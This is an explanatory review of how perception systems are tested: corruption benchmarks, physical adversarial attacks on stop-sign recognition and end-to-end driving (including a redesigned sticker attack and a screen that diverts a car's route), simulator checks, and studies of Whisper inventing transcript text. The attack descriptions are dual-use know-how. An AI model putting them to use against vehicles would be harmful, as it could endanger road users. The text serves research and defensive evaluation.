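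Averages can also hide severe weaknesses. GFNet, one of the models that Kong and colleagues tested, labels each lidar point as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They expressed its errors relative to a baseline model, whose errors count as 100:

| Dataset | Average of eight disturbances | Interference from other lidars | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI-C | 108.7 | 198.9 | 61.7 |
| nuScenes-C | 92.6 | 45.3 | 152.5 |

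On the first dataset, GFNet's average was close to the baseline's, but it made almost twice as many errors as the baseline under interference. On the second, it handled interference far better than the baseline but motion blur much worse. Kong and colleagues suggest that differences in the lidars and in how each dataset was recorded affect what models learn. A car maker therefore cannot assume that a published ranking will hold for its own sensors.

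Later benchmarks focus on fused systems. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) covers ten kinds of disturbance, and *MSC-Bench* (2025) tests six detection methods and four road-mapping methods under 16. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) uses 13 combinations that disturb the camera and the lidar separately or together. Researchers still use the older benchmarks, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). But the benchmarks differ in how they create disturbances, how severe the disturbances are and how they calculate scores. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) therefore treats published results only as context and bases its claims on its own runs of the models. These differences also make it hard to tell from published scores how much fused detectors have improved since 2023.

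### Rare scenes

A corruption changes how a scene looks but usually not what is in it, so unusual events need a separate test. *WOD-E2E*, by Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo (2025), provides one with 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long. Some show animals or furniture on the road, and others show cyclists losing control or people in uniform directing traffic. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving logs, automatic filters selected about 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total.

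The filters relied partly on labels from automatic detection and tracking software, so they were less likely to select a scene if the software had missed the crucial object. Manual selection and searches with Google's Gemini model may have found some of these scenes.

The benchmark scores the path that a model plans from camera images. Human raters find the moment when the event becomes visible and rate three possible paths from 0 to 10. The model's path is then compared with each of them:

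score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the distance between the model's path and the rated path, divided by the distance allowed. At higher speeds, the allowance after five seconds is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise. A path within the allowance gets the full rating, and one at twice the allowance gets a tenth of that rating. The model's score is the best of the three results, averaged over two moments, with a minimum of 4.

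In the 2025 competition, the methods that Xu and colleagues describe scored between 7.54 and 7.99. These averages are hard to interpret because the minimum score is 4, which one model received even though it turned right where every rated path turned left. An average of 8 could mean fairly good driving everywhere, or perfect paths in two thirds of the scenes and the minimum score in the rest. The score also doesn't distinguish bad paths caused by missed objects from those caused by poor decisions about objects the model had recognised.

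Training on rare scenes helped only a little. When Xu and colleagues trained a simple baseline on the new data, its score on a separate internal test rose from 7.14 to 7.22. Images from all around the car raised it to 7.30.

### A stop sign in fog and low light

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, combined conditions that most benchmarks test separately. The team, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph in CARLA. They averaged the confidence of five detectors that the object was a stop sign, and required an average of at least 0.75 by the time the car reached its stopping distance:

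stopping distance = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second, the result is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. The team used the dry-road figure, 25.55 metres, in every simulation, so the test was too lenient in rain.

The first 972 scenarios combined different levels of cloud, rain, fog and sun angle with a clear or partly hidden sign. Many caused no problem, and fog and a low sun angle had the greatest effect of the weather settings. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and altered signs. Results from both sets include:

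| Scenario | Average confidence at 25.55 metres |
|---|---|
| Normal sign partly hidden by an ambulance, clear weather | about 0 |
| Altered sign, clear daylight | about 0.40 |
| Altered sign, clear weather, very low sun angle | about 0.40 |
| Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | about 0.02 |
| Normal sign partly hidden by a tree, heavy rain, fog, low sun | about 0.70 |

All five scenarios failed the test. The parked ambulance did more harm than the altered sign in clear daylight. The altered sign lowered the detectors' average confidence and made it unstable. Confidence fell to about 0.15 at 32 metres, rose to 0.70 at 23 metres and fell again to 0.42 at 17 metres.

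The near-total failure in fog does not show how much the alteration contributed, because fog also lowered confidence in normal signs. The low-sun test is a poor test of glare because Vassilev and colleagues set the sun 10° below the horizon, although they describe it as shining into the camera.

The detectors were trained on general photographs, not driving data, and the team chose the 0.75 threshold for this test, so the absolute results do not apply to commercial cars. The team checked the simulation with two runs in a real vehicle, in which a person partly blocked the sign. At 10 mph, average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was about 10 metres from the sign, then recovered. At 25 mph, it stayed near zero until the car reached its stopping distance of 19 metres, then rose. Neither run tested fog, sun or an altered sign.

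### Speech in noise, echoing rooms and conversation

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, built a similar benchmark for speech recognition. They applied 114 disturbances to audiobooks and TED talks, and added real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. They measured how much each condition raised the word error rate (WER), then divided the increase by the estimated loss of sound quality, so that errors in easier recordings count more. The result is a score, with lower being better, and not a percentage of words:

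| Model | WER on clean speech | Background noise | Echo and room acoustics | Accents | Conversation, near microphone | Conversation, far microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 34.9 | 40.9 |
| Nvidia Canary | 6.0% | 4.4 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 36.7 | 45.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 37.3 | 60.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

Conversation was much harder to transcribe than speech with background noise, even with a nearby microphone, so distance from the microphone explains only part of the difficulty. Overlapping voices and informal speech probably explain much of the rest.

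The low scores for background noise need some caution because Shah and colleagues tested only signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20, 30 and 40 decibels. Speech has ten times the power of the noise at 10 decibels and 10,000 times at 40 decibels, which is close to a silent background. The benchmark did not test noise as loud as the speech. The published score also averages all four levels, so it does not show the WER at each one, which a clinic would need to judge whether a system suits a noisy ward.

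Canary made fewer errors than Whisper on clean speech and ranked first on a popular public leaderboard, but it came fifth in this benchmark's ranking for ordinary disturbances. Whisper large-v2, tenth on the leaderboard, came first. Canary was especially sensitive to echo. On accented Spanish, its WER rose by 205 percentage points, which is possible only if it inserted more than one extra word for every word spoken. A later section examines such invented text.

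Models that coped well with noise did not necessarily resist attacks, so a developer would need to test for both. When Shah and colleagues used projected gradient descent to calculate a separate attack for each recording, the WER of wav2vec 2.0 large rose by 31 percentage points, compared with 54 for Whisper large-v2 and 62 for Canary. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for newer services.

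### Simulated and real conditions

Dong and colleagues report that detectors performed consistently in simulated weather and on real recordings of bad weather, although they accept that a gap remains. This consistency makes the benchmark useful for comparing models, but performance could still drop by quite a different amount in real fog than in simulated fog. Most of these benchmarks also apply one disturbance at a time, whereas a car in real fog may also have drops on its lens and a wet road ahead.

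Recordings of real weather make it harder to tell why a detector fails. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes DENSE, a dataset from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe, which includes fog with visibility between 20 and 100 metres. If a detector trained elsewhere does badly on such data, the cause could be the fog, the unfamiliar roads or a different lidar. Simulation avoids this problem because researchers can compare the same street with and without fog. DENSE also includes 1,500 samples from a fog chamber, where researchers can control the fog but cannot reproduce a whole road network.

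Developers can also become too familiar with public test data. Dong and colleagues had no access to KITTI's hidden test labels, so they built KITTI-C from its public validation set, which developers commonly use to choose between versions of a model. The software that creates the disturbances is also public, so a model trained on the same simulated fog could improve its score without becoming any better in real fog. When Kong and colleagues trained a more robust model, they deleted lidar points at random instead of copying the benchmark's disturbances, because the pattern of real disturbances is hard to predict.

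Waymo kept the test ratings for its rare scenes hidden, so methods could not copy them directly. But Poutine, the best of the methods that Xu and colleagues describe, used the benchmark's scoring formula as its training reward, so part of its lead may come from fitting that formula.

Outsiders often cannot check whether a speech model's training data overlaps with the test data. Special effects affected Whisper so little that Shah and colleagues suspect its training data included music or film soundtracks. OpenAI has not released that data, so nobody else can rule out that it also included some of the test recordings.

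## Tests of complete vehicles in simulation and on the road

Vehicle-level tests run the detector inside a complete driving system and count system-level failures such as collisions and missed stops. Most are done in simulation, where a failure hurts nobody.

### How a vehicle absorbs perception errors

The tracker filters out many detection errors. In one common design, it starts to track an object after a set number of consecutive detections and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, requires four detections and six misses. At 20 frames per second, the detector must therefore miss a stop sign for 0.3 seconds before the tracker drops it. If the detector had an independent 50% chance of missing the sign in each frame, it would miss the sign in all of six given frames only 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). At a miss rate of 98%, it would miss all six 89%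 of the time.

The distance at which the misses occur also matters. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². If it first detects the sign at 40 metres, it has almost two seconds to confirm the detection before it must brake.

The planner leaves margins too. If the detector places a cyclist 20 centimetres too far to the right, a car that keeps a wide gap will still pass safely. Other sensors may also reveal the error, for example when lidar receives an echo from a pedestrian the camera missed.

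### Attacks on stop signs in a full driving system

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how much of an attack's effect survives these later stages. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three published attacks: RP2, which Eykholt and colleagues used to make their stickers, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. They placed the signs beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. Earlier researchers had often driven or walked straight at the sign, which a car on the road does not do.

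They then calculated how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges, and fed those rates into the SVL driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of real frames in one range, the software randomly deleted 60% of the simulated detections in that range. A tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner, and standard steering and speed controllers handled the rest of the driving.

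The attacks made the detectors miss the stop sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, depending on the attack and the detector. But the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. With SIB, for example, the YOLOv3 detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake, so the tracker continued to track it.

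The 71.2% miss rate also overstates the stickers' effect. It comes from YOLOv2, an old detector that never found even a normal stop sign beyond 20 metres. Averaging the published rates for the normal sign in the same way gives a miss rate of about 66%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

### A redesigned attack

Wang and colleagues concluded that the earlier attacks had optimised for the wrong views. The width of a sign in the image is:

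s = L · f / D

Here L is the sign's real width, f the camera's focal length and D the distance. When the car is far away, s grows slowly, so the camera records more frames in which the sign is small than frames in which it is large. At constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². The camera therefore records four times as many frames with the sign around 50 pixels wide as with it around 100. Earlier attacks had given all sizes equal weight.

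The redesigned attack, SysAdv, uses the 1/s² weighting. It also ignores distances at which the car could no longer stop in time, or at which the detector would not have seen the sign anyway. The results changed sharply:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Runs past the stop line, original attack | Runs past the stop line, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
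| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result required a further adjustment to the pattern. On YOLOv5, the overall miss rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, but violations at 35 mph went from occurring in none of the ten runs to occurring in all of them. The overall rate was a poor guide to the danger because it counted misses the car could tolerate the same as misses it could not.

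The original FTE attack did cause violations when the team limited braking to a gentler 3.4 m/s². At 35 mph, it caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. A car that brakes gently has to start braking earlier, at distances where the attack worked better.

An older attack, a pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt, led to simulated collisions in about 47% of runs across three detectors and three speeds. A redesigned version of the attack raised this to 82%. The published comparison gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so weak detectors may explain some of these crashes. Still, the finding that earlier attacks had no effect on driving applies only to the stop signs and settings in the main test.

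The simulation probably also overstated the tracker's performance. It deleted detections independently from frame to frame, whereas real misses tend to come in clusters, which cause a tracker to lose an object. On the other hand, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and the simulated car had no lidar or map as a backup for detecting the sign. Wang and colleagues suggest cross-checking cameras against lidar, but do not consider it a complete defence, since earlier research had produced objects that evade both.

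### Early demonstrations on production cars

Two well-known demonstrations had already used production cars. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed three small stickers on the road, and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot followed them towards oncoming traffic as if they marked a lane. Tesla replied that a driver could easily override the system by steering or braking.

In 2020, researchers at McAfee, a security company, stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the "3". The Mobileye camera in 2016 Tesla models read the sign as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to accelerate. A newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign. The demonstration showed that a cheap alteration could change what a real car did, but it involved driver assistance in only one make of car and could not show how common the weakness was.

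### Sign recognition in four commercial cars

Several researchers from the 2023 simulation study later tested a wider range of cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five possible models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they tested, and they call the tested cars C1 to C4.

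The team tested stop signs and 25 mph signs with patterns from RP2, SIB and FTE. They had no access to the cars' software (a black-box attack), so they designed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on it to fool the cars as well. Not every car recognises both signs, so there were five combinations of car and sign, and 30 tests in all. In each test, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the sunny roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign on its display when the driver needed it.

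| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Sign still in memory after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The RP2 pattern designed on Faster R-CNN and the SIB pattern designed on YOLOv5 each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. In the original work, RP2 had transferred between research models in only 18.9% of cases, so this popular car's stop-sign detection was easier to fool than the research models. Neither pattern worked on C1, and none of the speed-limit patterns worked on any car. FTE, which had fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle, failed in every test. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

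The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. With the car stationary, the team showed it an unaltered sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. A tracker typically discards an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. One second of correct detection at any point on the approach is therefore enough to defeat an attempt to hide the sign. Wang and colleagues call this use of memory "spatial memorization" and propose it as a major reason why the attacks failed.

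Differences between the cars' detectors must account for at least part of the result, because memory cannot explain all of it. C1 resisted all six attacks without memorising stop signs, and the only car that any attack fooled was C2, which did memorise them.

The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. A car that covers the last 50 metres at 5 mph has about 22 seconds to recognise the sign, but at 30 mph it has less than four. If an attack had a 90% chance of working in each second, independently of the others, it would hide the sign for the whole approach about 9% of the time at 5 mph and about 68% at 30 mph.

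Each test was also run only three times, and an attack that works half the time will fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts all sales by the five candidate brands, as if every model of a brand used the same system. The study also measured what the display showed, and one cannot tell from a missing icon whether the car, or an attentive driver, would have stopped.

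### Hiding a sign and inventing one

A car that memorises the signs it detects is harder to attack by hiding a sign, because the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could memorise it. The same memory makes the car more vulnerable to attacks that cause it to detect a sign that isn't there, since these need to succeed only once.

In a car that stores every detection, an attack that hides an object must work in every frame, but a pattern that produces a false sign needs to work only once. If 20 frames are independent, a hiding attack that works in 95% of frames succeeds in all 20 with a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36%. A pattern that produces a false sign in only 5% of frames does so at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The false-sign attack would therefore succeed more often, even though the hiding attack scores 19 times as high on the usual measure,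 the success rate per frame.

Real frames are correlated because, at 20 frames per second, neighbouring images show the sign from nearly the same distance and angle, in the same light. An attack that works in one frame will therefore probably work in the next. If all 20 frames always gave the same result, the hiding attack would succeed in 95% of approaches and the false sign would appear in 5%. Real results should usually fall between these figures and those for independent frames.

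Wang and colleagues built this asymmetry into two corrected measures of success, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, which invent a sign:

SysHA = ∏ (h_i)^(d / nvt)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − a_i)^(d / nvt)

The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the terms for all stretches of the approach. The detection distance, d, is divided into n stretches, and h_i and a_i are the shares of frames in stretch i in which the hiding and appearing attacks work. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise a sign, so it has d/(vt) chances to do so. If each attack works in half the frames and the car has five chances, the hiding attack succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and the appearing attack in 96.9%.

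RP2's success rates on YOLOv2 over six 5-metre stretches, from nearest to farthest, were 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%, an average of 56.8%. At 30 mph, SysHA is about 15% with a memorisation time of one second and about 2% with half a second. The experiments on cars established only that one second was long enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged SysHA over 20 memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. They report 6.6% for RP2 and 5.2% for FTE.

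The SIB attack has both a hiding and an appearing version, which allows a direct comparison:

| Attacker's position | Hiding, average per frame | Hiding, SysHA | False sign, SysAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the detector | 87.1% | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Transfer to six other detectors | 38.9% | 12.4% | 64.2% |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the hiding version worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing version, yet SysAA was almost twice SysHA. The correction also affects how useful more elaborate attacks are. One refinement raised the per-frame success of a false stop sign from below 70% to above 80%, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

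These corrected rates were calculated for research detectors. The team did not try to make the four cars display false signs, so the predicted gap between the rates for hiding and inventing signs is untested on commercial systems. The formulas also treat the chances to memorise a sign as independent, which can understate the rate for hiding signs and overstate the rate for inventing them. They still show that a per-frame average is hard to interpret without knowing what the car keeps in memory.

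### End-to-end driving in a closed loop

In an open-loop test, the system's decisions do not affect the images that follow. A closed-loop test feeds each steering or braking command back into the simulation, which then calculates the next view. Small errors can accumulate there, but the car can also recover from them.

A test can use a driving simulator without being closed-loop. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) put patterned patches on trucks in CARLA, then scored the detector on images sampled from several viewpoints. *AdvScene* (2026) criticises tests on fixed images because they cannot vary the viewpoint or the camera's path for the same patch in the same scene. It proposes mapping the conditions under which one fixed patch keeps working.

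End-to-end planners can respond very differently to physical and digital attacks. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. On one representative drive, physical patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent the car off the road or the wrong way. Across many drives, the planner GTRS-Dense lost at most 3.3% of its score to patches but did much worse under digital attacks. *Off the Rails* attributes the small loss to the limits of a single patch that has to work everywhere, rather than to the planner's robustness.

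Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, ran closed-loop tests of two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a busy 1,130-metre route in CARLA. They disturbed only the camera images and left the other sensors intact. One disturbance imitated blur from sound waves that shake a camera's stabiliser, another imitated electromagnetic interference, and the third added ghost objects to the images digitally. The driving score is:

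driving score = percentage of route completed × product of penalties

For example, each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and each collision with a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5. A car that finishes the route but hits four vehicles scores 100 × 0.6^4, or about 13.

Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 when every frame was blurred, and to 36 when only every eleventh frame was blurred, or about twice a second. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a tracker will always compensate for brief errors, since an end-to-end system may have no separate tracker.

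The other results were erratic. Under the strongest interference, Transfuser scored 0.26 when the interference affected every frame, 100 when it affected every fourth frame and 21.6 when it affected every eleventh. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but reached 100 in three of the nine runs with interference. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important. With only one route, chance events in traffic could also produce differences this large, so the tests reveal severe failures but don't reliably estimate how often they occur.

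Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, tried to lead a car to the wrong destination, rather than cause a collision, while it continued to obey traffic rules. The attacker drives in front of the car with a screen on the back of their own vehicle. The screen shows patterns designed to make the car turn left, turn right or go straight, and a rear camera checks how the car responds. If the car turns too little, the screen switches to a stronger pattern.

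In CARLA, this diverted the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. A test that counted only crashes would have recorded most of these trips as safe. The attacker needs either the victim's model or a similar one, and must stay in front of the victim for much of the journey. A deployed car could compare its position with its planned route and raise an alarm, whatever its cameras show, so the result is stronger evidence about the driving models than about a complete robotaxi service.

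### Small physical vehicles

Researchers often use model cars to test real cameras and motors at low cost. Sun and colleagues repeated their attack on a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving kit. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, compared several attacks on small robots that follow a track with one camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack, with ten trials per attack. Their measurements came from the more powerful of two platforms:

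| Attack | Average change in steering command | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| False steering commands inserted after the neural network | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Altered pixels (projected gradient descent) | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Deliberate delays | below 0.1 | 75.4% |

Only the projected lines worked from outside the vehicle. For the other attacks, Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software, and someone with that much access can take over the steering directly. The pixel attack ran on the robot's own computer and increased processing time by 3,360%, so some of its effect on steering may have come from late commands rather than the altered images.

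The projector result is the most relevant to perception because the network followed the lines, as it had been trained to do. But a robot with one camera, no map and a top speed of about 7 km/h lacks most of the ways a full-size car could detect the deception.

### Searching for failures without an attacker

Developers also use simulation to find ordinary situations in which a driving system fails. The simplest approach is to vary a scenario's settings, such as the speed of a crossing pedestrian or the position of a parked van, and run every combination. But ten settings with ten values each give ten billion combinations, which is too many to run. Search methods therefore use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones.

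*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a platform that tests end-to-end driving systems in dangerous simulated traffic. It first records the tested system driving through a simulated scene. It then selects a dangerous but physically possible new path for a nearby vehicle and runs the scene again. A generative model turns the simulated traffic into realistic camera images, and the tested system uses them to plan a path. The simulator moves the car along that path, and the cycle repeats.

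A search of this kind can find a crash in almost any scene if it may make other drivers behave absurdly. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, deals with this by looking for the most likely route to a failure:

maximise Σ log p(x_t), over sequences of events that end in a failure

Here x_t stands for the disturbances at time t, such as a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading, and p is their probability under a model of normal traffic. A crash that requires one 1-in-100 event ranks above one that requires two independent 1-in-100 events, which coincide once in 10,000 cases. An algorithm, often one that learns by trial and error, proposes the disturbances and receives a higher reward for more likely failures. The ranking's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the probability model, and the list of likely failures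 does not provide an estimate of the total crash rate.

Replaying recorded drives avoids having to invent the behaviour of other road users. Engineers feed the stored sensor data to a new version of the software and check, for instance, whether it now detects a cyclist whom the old version missed. This works well for testing perception but less well for testing driving. If the new software brakes earlier or changes lane, the recorded camera images come from the wrong position, and a recorded car behind may drive into the test vehicle because it cannot react. Developers can replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that respond, and generate new images for the changed position, but the test then depends on models again.

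### Checking simulators against reality

A simulator's physics and its images need separate checks, because one can be accurate when the other is not. Engineers can check the physics by driving the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on a test track, then comparing speeds, positions and stopping distances. Images that look realistic to people may still affect a neural network differently from real ones, so engineers also need to compare the detector's errors on matching real and simulated scenes.

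The 2023 stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using detection rates from a real road instead of the simulator's images. They also cite earlier work in which results from the same simulator correlated strongly with physical tests. That supports the braking and control part of their experiment, but they still list the effect on real driving systems as an open question. The two real-vehicle runs by Vassilev and colleagues were a more limited check because the runs left out the simulated weather.

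The results of failure searches need especially careful checking, because an algorithm that looks for crashes will also find ones caused by errors in the simulator. A pedestrian who disappears from a generated image for half a second can cause a collision that would not have happened with a real camera. Engineers therefore have to inspect each failure and reproduce a sample of them on a track, with dummies in place of people. They also need to repeat some scenarios that the system passed on the track, since a simulator that makes pedestrians too easy to see would hide real failures.

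## Experiments on transcripts that contain invented text

Whisper often outputs an invented sentence when given a silent recording. It can also add one to an otherwise accurate transcript of speech. Readers may find these hallucinations harder to spot than misheard words because the invented text is usually fluent.

### How a decoder comes to invent a sentence

Suppose a patient stops talking and the microphone records only a fan for 20 seconds. The decoder should mark the segment as containing no speech or end the text. If it outputs "thank" instead, it uses that word to predict the next one, and "you" becomes very likely. "For watching" is a common continuation of "thank you", and the decoder may complete the phrase because the audio contains no speech to make other words more likely.

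*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3, a version from late 2023, on 301,317 recordings of noise, natural sounds and silence. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these invented transcripts were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching", while others credited a subtitling community. These phrases probably come from video captions.

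Radford and colleagues found many incomplete or badly aligned transcripts in Whisper's training data and removed the worst sources they identified. If a caption stayed on screen over closing music, training on it would teach the model to link music with the caption's words. This explanation fits the phrases well but is a conjecture, because OpenAI has not released the data. A direct test would compare the same model trained with and without misaligned captions.

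Repetition loops have a similar explanation. Once the decoder has written a phrase twice, the text so far makes a third copy more likely. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested several versions of Whisper on clips in which a sound or word occurred a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, large-v3-turbo, which has 4 decoder layers instead of 32, wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the clip contained.

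The evidence about which parts of the network contribute is firmer. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, ran large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city noise, and it produced text for 99.97% of them, most often the word "so". They then switched off some of the decoder's attention heads, components that relate each token to earlier ones. Switching off three of the 20 heads in every decoder layer (heads 1, 6 and 11) lowered the rate to 24.1%, so these heads help to cause the invented text. Conformer-CTC, a recogniser without a decoder of this kind, produced text for only 13.5% of the same clips, although its different training data may also have helped.

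The encoder also contributes to hallucinations. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from the encoder's internal states which noise clips would lead to text. For large-v3, it scored about 0.8, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, so some of what leads to a hallucination is already present before the decoder writes anything.

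### Careless Whisper

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's online Whisper service on interviews with 437 people. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to produce speech. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group.

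The researchers ran every audio segment through the transcription system twice in April and May 2023, because invented text often changed between runs while the real words stayed much the same. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash. A program selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human transcript. The researchers then checked these segments by hand.

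They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Counting both runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, about 1.2% of the total. The researchers judged 38% of the 312 to be harmful:

| Type of harm | Share of hallucinated transcripts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual content or stereotypes | 19% | A boy who took an umbrella also "killed a number of people" |
| False names, relationships or health details | 13% | An invented question about a woman's "handicap" |
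| False authority | 8% | Thanks to viewers, or a link to a website |

The 38% is the researchers' judgement of what harm the text could do, since they did not track how the transcripts were used. It amounts to roughly one potentially harmful transcript in 220. The true rate of hallucinations was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained when Koenecke and colleagues matched the groups by age, education and other characteristics. Pauses explain part of it. On average, 41% of each segment from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the control group. According to the study's statistical model, this difference in silence would raise the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, but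 the odds were about 42% higher for speakers with aphasia, so something else about the speech or the recordings probably matters too.

Barański and colleagues tested the effect of gaps more directly. They took 80 recordings that large-v3 had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of transcripts when the added sounds lasted one second, 11.9% at 10 seconds and 44.5% at 30 seconds. Pure silence had nearly the same effect as noise. The speech was unchanged, so the added stretches must have caused the errors. The experiment did not test pauses in the middle of a sentence.

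### Other services and later versions

Koenecke and colleagues also gave the 187 segments to six other systems, two from Google and one each from Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable hallucinations and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time.

The comparison favoured the competitors because it used only segments on which Whisper had failed. A system that hallucinated as often as Whisper, but on unrelated segments, would have about a 7% chance of transcribing all 187 without hallucinating. All six are unlikely to have been that lucky, so Whisper almost certainly hallucinated more often than most of them. But the result does not show that other systems never invent text. Nvidia's Canary, for example, inserted many extra words when Shah and colleagues tested it on accented Spanish.

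When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Chance cannot explain such a large drop, because 125 of the segments had produced hallucinations in both earlier runs. The researchers attribute the drop to an update in late November. They also re-ran 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new hallucination.

A study of stuttered speech, presented at the Interspeech conference in 2025, found a similar improvement. Sridhar and Wu, in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, tested two versions of Whisper on 2,621 three-second podcast clips, which one of them had transcribed by hand. Both researchers stutter. They found hallucinations at these rates:

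| Type of speech | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| All stuttered clips | 14% | 2.9% |
| Prolonged sounds | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| Repeated sounds, such as "j-j-just" | 22.6% | 6.9% |

Stuttered speech still triggered about three times as many hallucinations as fluent speech in large-v3. Large-v2 often added stock phrases, foreign text or long unrelated passages, while large-v3 often added one or two words that completed a sentence. Readers are less likely to notice these short additions. Large-v3 also turned some repeated sounds into animal noises, such as "oink oink", which Sridhar and Wu classed as degrading.

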